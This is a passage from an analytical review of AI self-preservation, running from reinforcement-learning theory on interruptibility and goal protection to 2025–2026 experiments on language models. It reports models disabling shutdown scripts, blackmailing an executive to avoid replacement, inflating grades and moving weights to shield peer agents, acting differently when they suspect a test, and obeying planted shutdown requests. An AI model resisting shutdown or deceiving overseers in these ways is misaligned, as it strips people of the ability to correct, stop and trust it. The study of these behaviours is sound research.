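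Suppose the goal pays 50 and the detour costs 4. Walking straight down the corridor then pays 25 on average, and pressing the button first pays 46. A trial-and-error learner can keep a table with one number for each move from each square, and raise or lower these numbers according to the rewards that follow. Trips that begin with the button end better, so the number for turning towards the button rises until the learner always turns that way. Nothing in the table needs to represent whether the agent is running. This is implicit dependence, like the cheap vacuum cleaner's voltage threshold, except that the learner found the rule itself. (If it received negative rewards while running and none afterwards, it would learn to seek out the interruption.)

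The learner has an advantage over AIXI, which can't learn from its own death. The training program starts a new episode after each interruption and keeps the table from the old one, so the learner can try the corridor hundreds of times and learn from each failure. A machine that somebody switches off only once can't learn this way. It will avoid the switch only if it learned to do so from earlier interruptions after which training continued, or if it can work out what would happen.

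Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions also depends on its learning rule, as Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying is more valuable, but when it rains, a person takes over and brings the robot back inside. The designers want the robot to learn its job as if these interruptions didn't happen.

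Two common learning rules give different results. Both keep an estimate Q(s,a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move this estimate towards a target that combines the reward r just received with an estimate for the next situation s′:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$$

Here γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if a person forces it. Q-learning replaces a′ with the action that has the highest estimated value.

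Suppose sorting is worth 6, carrying a box in from the yard is worth 10, and a forced return is worth 0. It rains half the time, the robot can't foresee it, and future rewards aren't discounted. Under Sarsa, going into the yard is worth 5 on average, because half the time the next action is a forced return, so the robot learns to stay inside. Under Q-learning, going into the yard is worth 10, because carrying a box is the best action there even when someone prevents it, so the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property as long as the robot explores enough and still makes enough of its own choices. Sarsa lacks the property, but a small change to its rule provides it.

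The guarantee covers only interruptions that replace the robot's action with another. If the person cut the power in the yard and ended the episode, there would be no next action for Q-learning to include in its estimate. Half of the trips outside would end with no reward, so Q-learning would also value going out at 5, and the robot would stay inside. Neither rule contains a self-model, so whether the robot avoids interruptions or ignores them depends entirely on how they enter the learner's estimates.

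### Counting outcomes

The coffee robot has one goal, but Alexander Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 how agents would behave under most goals. In a simple case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or carry on and then choose among three others. If we assign rewards to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to get the highest reward. An agent that cares enough about the long run will therefore carry on three times out of four. If carrying on led to n outcomes, the fraction would be n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent with 99 outcomes.

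The argument requires only that swapping the rewards between outcomes doesn't change how likely they are, not that the rewards are independent of one another. Suppose the rewards are 9 for shutting down and 5, 3 and 1 for the other three outcomes, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the 9 with any of the other rewards gives a goal for which the agent carries on. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three equally likely counterparts that favour carrying on.

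This agent needs to know only which outcomes each action makes available. Being switched off is one of these outcomes, and the calculation treats it like the others. If staying on led only to a locked room, while shutting down led to a choice among three outcomes after a restart, most randomly chosen goals would favour shutting down. The calculation measures how many options the agent still has, and staying on usually, but not always, leaves it with more.

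The fraction also depends on what counts as one outcome. If the agent could choose to shut down either in the corridor or on its dock, and its goals distinguished the two, shutdown would count as two outcomes and the fraction would fall to three in five. A more basic problem is that engineers don't choose goals at random.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár (2023) tried to apply the argument to trained agents, and Thorstad examines their result in detail. In their model, training constrains how an agent behaves in the situations it meets but leaves open what it would value in new ones. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that would have led to the best performance in training. They construct a new situation in which one action shuts the agent down and others lead to states it can revisit indefinitely. For any reward function that favours shutdown,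 swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of these states produces one that favours staying on, provided the agent discounts later rewards only slightly. With enough such states, the trained agent would almost certainly avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Suppose someone who has learned not to steal finds a pet albino snake unattended. They have never been in this situation and could steal the snake, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. We would still expect them to walk away, because they have learned something general about theft. Trained networks also generalise, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

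This is a strong objection to treating every possible goal as equally likely, but it doesn't show which lesson an agent will generalise from its training. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) points out that an agent is useful on long projects only if it persists through setbacks. An agent that has learned to work around broken tools and missing files might treat a shutdown order as one more obstacle. In that case, what its training rewarded matters more than how many outcomes are open to it.

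### Protecting a goal

Omohundro argued that almost all systems will also protect their utility functions, since an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its later versions still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because the agent's rule for learning from experience stays fixed.

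In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it wins 60 per cent of its games. If it used the command, its later self would see every move as equally good and would win only 5 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value an action, where u_t is the agent's current utility function, u_{t+1} is the one it will have after the action, and V is the value of everything that follows:

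$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The superscript on V shows which policy the agent expects to follow later. With π, the agent assumes it will keep following its present policy, while with π_{t+1} it uses the policy it will actually have after the modification. The table gives the value per game in the chess example.

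| Type of agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goal it will have then, so it gains by adopting a goal that is always satisfied. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility, much like the reinforcement-learning agent that Ring and Orseau gave a delusion box. It might instead become indifferent to shutdown. Everitt and colleagues do not work out which would happen.

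An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its current goal but overlooks how a modification would affect its later choices. It has no reason to use or avoid the command, so it might ruin its play by accident. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents with a dualistic picture of the world are typically ignorant, because in that picture an agent's actions can't change the agent itself.

A realistic agent predicts how it would act after modifying itself and judges the result by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes to will choose actions that are just as good by the original goal. Hibbard's earlier proof covered only agents that reject any change that isn't a strict improvement, while this theorem covers every optimal policy, however it chooses between equally good options. The theorem still allows harmless changes,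 such as rewriting the code to run faster.

Protecting a goal by planning therefore requires more self-reference than staying switched on. The coffee robot needs only one variable, but the realistic chess agent has to predict what a version of itself with a different goal would choose. A trial-and-error learner might learn the same caution without predicting anything, by finding that it loses games after using the command. But this would work only if its trainers kept rewarding it for wins after it had replaced its own measure of success.

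The theorem assumes that the agent already knows which actions would modify it and how, while a real agent would have to learn this. It also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. A realistic agent wouldn't replace its utility function, but it might hack the chess program to report false wins. Preserving a goal also isn't always desirable. If the designers had specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If they had made it explore at random, it might remove this feature, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

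An agent's survival is distinct from the survival of its goal. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that someone will reprogram the coffee robot to tidy desks. The robot would keep running but no longer fetch coffee, so allowing this is worth 0.72, the same as allowing a shutdown with no replacement. Allowing a shutdown would not reduce the value if an equally good coffee robot took over.

Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions. For example, an agent whose rivals can read its code might serve its original goal by adopting a goal of taking revenge, because the rivals would then believe its threats.

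### Is survival a product of evolution?

In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to survive and dominate. Animals have such drives because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them. They argued that AI systems have no such history, so they will have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

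Russell replied in an online debate that the coffee robot doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation. He argued that if an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and can press a button to disable a person who might switch it off, it will press the button even if the chance of a shutdown is tiny. This follows from the inequality q(s − r) > c if pressing the button carries no penalty, but with a penalty of 0.05 the robot would ignore small risks. LeCun answered that it would be foolish to give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. By this point, their disagreement had shifted from evolution to what goals engineers will give machines and how well the safeguards will work.

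A survival instinct and an instrumental reason to survive would also lead to different behaviour. A robot with the instinct would resist an equally good replacement, while a robot that stays on only to fetch the coffee would not. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't imply a survival instinct, but this doesn't answer an argument about instrumental reasons.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari revived the evolutionary idea in 2026. According to Digi24, a Romanian news site, he told *The Economist* that practically every entity first learns to survive as it develops, and in a separate article he called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent. In response, the psychologist and neuroscientist Peter Marshall argued in *The Conversation* that natural selection is a historical process in which traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common, and that it doesn't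 instruct an individual rabbit to stay alive.

Marshall also distinguishes an organism staying alive from an AI system staying switched on. A rabbit's life consists of the self-production that Maturana and Varela described. For example, the rabbit replaces its gut lining every few days, using food the lining absorbs. Death is the permanent end of this activity. Engineers and their infrastructure do the equivalent work for an AI system. In safety tests, some language models moved, renamed or disabled a script that would have shut them down. This let them continue their task but did nothing to maintain the systems they ran on. Marshall concludes that an unfinished task can be enough to make a system resist shutdown, and that this behaviour may be dangerous but doesn't demonstrate a desire to survive.

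Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that stories about an AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Chin takes self-preserving behaviour seriously as an engineering problem, but also attributes it to the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions rather than to an inner will to exist.

Harari's claim is false if it is meant to cover every agent. The coffee robot has no reason to stay switched on if it has a good replacement, and neither does an agent that receives only negative rewards while it runs. Even evolution doesn't always favour survival. Pacific salmon stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds and die soon after they breed.

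A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. If companies kept and copied the models that users were most attached to, traits that kept a model in use would become more common, whether or not the model represented anything about its own future. Marshall accepts that AI systems might undergo a comparable process of selection, but says this alone wouldn't tell us what continuing to operate means for an individual system. That is true, but selection could still produce systems that are hard to retire. Selection would work like trial-and-error learning, except that it would reject whole systems instead of lowering the numbers in a table.

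### From one goal to everything an agent values

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence by asking what an agent would do if its basic desires were random. He finds that rationality would still bias the agent's choices towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and keeping more choices open for later. He finds no separate bias towards self-preservation, and concludes that these three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

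Random desires can give an agent a small bias towards options with a certain outcome. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and we draw the utility of each outcome at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. It is therefore the best option about 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for each of the certain outcomes.

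An agent that switches itself off makes no further choices, so a bias towards keeping choices open favours staying on. But a bias towards leaving less to chance could favour a predictable shutdown over staying on with an uncertain future. Gallow's results therefore support one of the main ideas behind Turner's count, but also show that that idea needn't always lead to self-preservation.

Thorstad questions a different step in the instrumental argument, which infers that an agent will probably try to stay on because staying on would help it achieve a goal. This doesn't follow if staying on would harm the agent's other goals. Suppose the coffee robot also values leaving its off switch alone, so that interfering with the switch reduces the value of the outcome by a further w. Preventing the shutdown is then worth 0.85 − w, so the robot allows the shutdown if w is more than 0.13. To predict what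 the robot will do, we need to know everything it values and how much.

A defender of the argument can reply that adding a second goal solves the problem only if its weight grows with the stakes. If a permanent shutdown threatened a thousand deliveries, allowing a 0.2 chance of it would have an expected value of 0.8 × 900 = 720, while preventing it would have an expected value of 899.95. The penalty for interfering would have to exceed about 180, so a weight that is enough for one cup of coffee would be far too small.

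Thorstad also points out that the agent in Thornley's theorem hasn't received a request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once asked to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. A request can also change what an agent believes. Suppose someone asks the coffee robot to stop and will certainly switch it off unless it prevents this. Preventing the shutdown is worth 0.85 and allowing it is worth 0. But the request may be a sign that the robot is about to do something terrible. If that harm would reduce the value of preventing the shutdown by 100, the robot should allow the shutdown if it thinks the chance of harm is above 0.85 per cent.

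This works only if the robot gives the request enough weight as evidence and cares about the harm. A robot that was certain of its judgement would treat the request as a mistake, and one that cared only about coffee would ignore any harm that didn't affect the coffee. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the argument could make such assumptions, but says they need to state and support them. Showing that an agent won't always do what people want doesn't show that it would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop.

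His main target is the claim that a competent agent about to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) would be hard to shut down. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. A robot that wants to serve coffee to people would have no one left to serve. An argument that agents often have some reason to avoid shutdown therefore doesn't show that they would avoid it in these circumstances. It does show that designers who give an agent a goal have usually also given it some reason to keep running, which they have to outweigh or remove.

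A robot that complies with a shutdown request may need a better model of itself than one that resists. A robot can resist using a single variable that tracks whether it is running. But to treat the request as evidence that its plan is dangerous, a robot has to represent what it is about to do and allow that its judgement may be wrong.

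## Do language models refer to themselves when they resist shutdown?

A language model usually has nothing like the gauge a robot can use to track its own battery. It can represent itself only through what it learned in training, the text it is given and perhaps its own internal activity, and a shutdown order normally arrives as more text. If the model interferes with the shutdown, the cause may be a representation of itself, but it may also be an unfinished task, a confusing instruction or a kind of story it learned in training. Most shutdown experiments can't separate these causes, though several from 2026 come closer.

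### What can a language model report about itself?

In the simplest tests, researchers ask a model for facts about its circumstances. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues released more than 13,000 questions on *situational awareness*, which includes a model's ability to identify itself as a language model, predict what it can do, and tell a test from ordinary use. All 16 models they tested did better than chance, but even the best scored far below people on some tasks. Correct answers are hard to interpret, because a model trained on thousands of pages about chatbots may complete "I am a language model made by" the same way it completes "The capital of France is".

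Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems from mid-2025 or earlier and judged situational awareness "weakly implausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The most rigorous study found evidence against the ability, and the two positive studies could not rule out that the models relied on memorised text. Stricter scoring of the studies changes the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

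Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the evaluation about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. This complicates shutdown experiments, because a model may behave differently in a scenario that looks staged.

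A harder test is whether a model knows things about itself that it couldn't have learned by reading about itself. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict simple features of its own answers, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to make the same predictions using records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

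A model's advantage at predicting its own behavior also doesn't have to come from introspection, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles another model. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues tested whether 21 open models' reports about their word preferences matched their own preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model, and found no evidence that they did. Unlike Binder's models, however, these had not been trained to predict their own behavior.

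A model's reports of its internal states are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic avoided this problem by causing the state himself. He added the activity pattern for a concept, such as shouting, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites later work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the representations a model can put into words are concentrated in its middle layers.

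A report that tracks an injected concept is a self-variable, though an unreliable one. But a model could have all these abilities without representing anything about whether it will keep running.

### Acting by self-prediction

Some alignment researchers argued in 2026 that language models act by predicting themselves. During training, a model predicts text that other people wrote. When it writes a reply, its prediction becomes the next word, and if software carries out its words as commands, predicting "I open the file" causes the file to be opened. On this account, an action is a belief that is more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. For someone reaching for a glass of water, "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" is not, because it will happen whatever they do.

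Supporters point to tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often noted that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It did so more often when it described the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation than when it described it as a trap. We would expect this from a model that writes whatever best fits the scene, but an agent with a stable goal might also behave differently if it concluded that nothing in the scene was real.

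Supporters of this account say it still lacks a full mathematical model. It also uses the term "self-prediction" loosely, because a model that continues a story about a fictional robot does much the same computation as one that writes its own next command, and so may not need a variable for the system doing the writing. But the account suggests that shutdown resistance could arise simply because resistance is the most likely continuation of the text.

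### An unfinished task and an unclear order

Early evidence came from questionnaires. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models trained more on human feedback more often said they preferred to avoid shutdown. These answers don't show what a model does when it has tools.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a computer and a series of simple maths problems, and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues counted how often each model interfered with the shutdown. Their published paper covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered to finish the problems.

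Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and weren't told clearly which came first. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then varied the wording across more models. Clearer instructions made a large difference, but some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguity explains much of the original result but not all of it.

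We can't tell from the maths problems whether these models represent themselves because, like the coffee robot without a replacement, they had a task that nobody else was going to finish. In one variation, telling the model that it would never run again made interference more common. This suggests that the task wasn't the whole explanation, although the message also made the scene more dramatic.

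Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating a model's task from its continued operation. The study tested 16 leading models, according to heise online's *Study: Large AI models resort to blackmail under "stress"*. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

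In one version, the replacement had the same goal as the original model and was more capable. A model that cared only about the goal would have had no reason to resist, yet several still resorted to blackmail. This is some evidence that those models preferred to continue existing. But to get this result from several models, Lynch and colleagues had to add details to the story, including that many people would be upset by the replacement, so a model may have acted for those people or done what the story seemed to call for. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

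### Orders that a model can verify

A model that ignores a shutdown request may suspect that the request didn't come from its operator. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting off a recording of an AI agent at work, adding a shutdown request and asking a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or have the software check the request for the operator's digital signature. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (sessions with real developers). The researchers tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten cut-off points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials.

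The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid an unauthorised request in a file or query result that the model had to read. The model should have carried on despite this request. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

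| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

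Fable 5 looks resistant without the signature check, but it also stopped for only one of the 32 planted requests, and with the check it always stopped. Its earlier failures could easily have been caution about who was asking, though the clear list of possible responses that came with the check may also have helped. Without the check, the model just carried on working in 77 per cent of the failures on the two benchmarks.

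In 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model kept going even after the software had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3, for example, verified a request and then asked for a postponement because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reasons models gave were that the request looked suspicious (39 per cent) and that the task came first (22 per cent). Some failures hardly count as resistance, such as the 18.5 per cent on SWE-chat in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

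None of the main categories of reasons the models gave concerns their own survival. This is weak evidence, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and in about half of the failures on SWE-bench the model gave none. The models' responses to different wordings of the request are more informative. In all three collections, models were most likely to stop when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Cancellation removes a reason to finish the task, but it shouldn't matter to a model whose goal is to keep running.

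### Swapping which system the model is

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should keep its current software or switch to a replacement that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether they told the model that it was the current software or the replacement, so a consistent adviser should recommend the same system both times.

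The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the current software when it has that role, and recommends the replacement when it has the other. This rate isn't automatically zero for a model without a bias. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25 per cent. But it would also make the opposite reversal, recommending against itself in both roles, 25 per cent of the time. We can remove this kind of noise by subtracting one from the other:

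$$\text{SPR}-\text{opposite reversals}=k_{\text{current}}-k_{\text{replacement}}$$

where k is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current software in the given role. For the coin-tosser, the difference is zero. Migliarini and colleagues report that opposite reversals were extremely rare, so the high rates they found reflect the assigned role.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast reached 77.7 per cent without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 reached 61.3, and GPT-5.1 only 20.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5 per cent. General ability didn't predict the result. The bias was strongest when the two systems were almost equally good. Models in the role of the current software brought up costs and risks of switching that the prompt hadn't mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when they were in the role of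 the replacement.

A third version asked each model to judge as an outsider. When the difference in scores was small, models in this role often preferred to keep the current software too, so some of this caution was reasonable. Across all the scenarios, the models' choices as outsiders consistently matched their choices as the replacement. In the most biased models, they matched the choices made as the current software poorly or not at all. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from models resisting replacement rather than overselling themselves.

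Longer reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot. It isn't clear why, because longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to recognise the test. Migliarini and colleagues looked for such effects by adding sentences to the prompts of two versions of Qwen3-30B:

| Added to the prompt | Version without extended reasoning | Version with extended reasoning |
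|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The researchers will also ask a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The second row suggests that what counts as the same system affects these models' responses, as it does with backups and copies. But a fine-tuned version of existing software would also be easier to install, which is an ordinary reason to accept it. The figures for the reasoning version are also noisy. Its rate without added text had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so only the fall to 3.2 per cent clearly exceeds the noise.

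Models may also favour their own product line. When Migliarini and colleagues used real product names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its low self-preservation rate may come from deference rather than good judgement.

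This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's choices can depend on which system it is. The prompt calls one of two systems "you", and the model's recommendation favors that system. This is a simple form of self-location, like that of a warehouse robot that has been told it is robot 7. But the experiment doesn't show that the model has a goal of staying on. The model might argue for whichever system the prompt assigns to it, as a lawyer argues for whichever side has hired her. A useful control would be to tell the model that it represents the current software but is not that software. If it resisted replacement just as strongly, the effect would be advocacy rather than self-preservation.

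### Training with a first-person stake

The role swap changes a model's prompt. Researchers can also change what the model learns through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it further on examples of the answers it should give. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used this method to teach a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to argue for its own continued operation.

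The training answers came in several versions. In one, the model explains why continuing to run matters to it. Asked whether it is alive, for example, it answers that it isn't alive biologically, but that it would lose its accumulated context and unfinished work in a shutdown. A "stripped" version removes the model's own stake but keeps the recommendation to keep the model running and the practical reasons for it.

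De la Fuente and Conmy then tested the models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement, migration and similar events. Another model questioned each one for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or action. The answers with the most explicit first-person stake produced the highest scores. In one conversation, a model working on a university help desk kept recommending that it stay available through an account migration, although the user repeatedly asked for only a short note about the incident. The judge gave this conversation an 8, which meant clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

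The result suggests that first-person reasons generalise better than practical ones, but the rewritten answers also make their reasons more explicit and spread them through the text. In another experiment from the same paper, a model learned from maths examples to put its final answers in a box. Only about 10 per cent of its answers to other questions had boxes. Adding a sentence that stated the rule to every training example raised this to about 94 per cent, and adding an irrelevant sentence raised it to 62 per cent. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain the effect of the irrelevant sentence. Added text can therefore change what a model learns for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning.

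A better control would use the same sentences about a different system, such as "the library's search engine would lose its accumulated context". If a model trained on those sentences defended itself as strongly, the sentences would not need to be about the model to have this effect. The experiment does show that a few texts about a machine's interest in continuing can make a model argue for its own continuation, even if it had no such tendency before.

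### Protecting another system

If shutdown resistance depends on a model's representation of itself, the model should resist less when another AI faces shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied models that could protect another AI agent. In one scenario, a model grades work by the agent that deserves to fail, and a failing grade leads to the agent's shutdown. In another, the model manages files on a server that also holds the agent's weights. Potter and colleagues counted cases in which a model inflated a grade, interfered with the shutdown, behaved differently when people appeared to be watching, or moved the weights to another machine.

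In research led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected another agent at least some of the time. The models learned from a document, prompt or memory summary how well they had worked with that agent before. They protected it more often when it had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but they also did so when it had been uncooperative. Song says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the agent.

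*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication on five of these models, found the same effect of past cooperation in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

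The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the amount of protection didn't differ significantly between the human and the AI agent. This is hard to explain as loyalty to other AI systems, or as a model counting similar systems as itself. Each combination of model, scenario and past relationship had about 50 trials, so the replication could have missed a moderate difference, but a large one is unlikely.

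Thilo Hagendorff's team at Stuttgart ran a similar experiment with researchers at Oxford. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that 17 models interfered with a partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of trials, compared with 8.4 per cent of control trials. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) describes the agents as sabotaging their own shutdown, but the more detailed reports describe a partner's. The researchers gave the agents no task except to explore their surroundings, so that finishing a job could not be the motive.

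Agents interfered more often when there were more of them and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less often when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Describing the shutdown as routine reduced it considerably, and an unrelated task stopped it almost completely.

The unrelated task had the opposite effect from the unfinished problems in Palisade's experiment, which gave models something to protect. A likely explanation is that an agent with nothing to do focuses on the most striking thing in its surroundings, here a partner's shutdown, while an agent with a job ignores the shutdown unless it gets in the way. According to etailment, interference rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

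A model can protect another system without representing itself as the one at risk, just as the coffee robot can guard the coffee machine's plug. So a model that behaves similarly when it is about to be shut down doesn't necessarily have a self-model. But Potter and colleagues also found that models protected themselves more when another agent was present, and nobody has established why.

### Tasks, stories and trained characters

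The instrumental explanation is that models avoid shutdown because they have something to finish. This fits the cancelled tasks in ShutdownMod and many of the reasons models gave there, but it fits the experiments on protecting others much less well. A model that inflates another agent's grade is failing at its own task, and the agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study had almost nothing to finish. Ambiguous orders also can't explain why some models continue after they have verified a request, or after someone has explicitly forbidden them to interfere.

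Imitation could explain more of this. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that one agent compared a shutdown to murder if it would destroy data connected with another system's memory or identity. The researchers concluded that the agents were reproducing arguments and behaviour from their training data. This would also explain why a routine shutdown provoked less interference, since few stories have characters who resist one. But imitation can explain almost any result, because human writing includes people who fight death and people who accept it. The explanation needs to predict which of them a model will imitate.

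Imitation can also involve self-reference. A model that continues a story about a threatened machine may have to identify that machine as the one whose commands it is writing. If it gets this wrong, it might write a defiant speech for the machine but issue no commands, or issue commands that protect a different system.

The character a model acquires in later training probably also matters. Duke University's *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026) mentions the possibility that models trained not to cause harm count deleting another AI as harm. This fits the replication's finding that models protected people and AI agents about equally. It also fits the behavior of the Claude models that openly refused to grade another agent because they considered its shutdown unethical. A model could refuse on principle without any preference about its own future.

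Training a model to have a different character can reduce such behaviour. Chloe Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on answers that reflect a philosophy of impermanence. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated this with a modified recipe and measured how often the model let someone die or copied its own weights out in two test scenarios. The average rate fell from above 40 per cent to about 4 per cent after training. But in another experiment, they trained Li's original model further on ordinary, unrelated answers, and at the worst point it had lost 88 per cent of the improvement. A version first trained on documents about the philosophy lost 39 per cent. They ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

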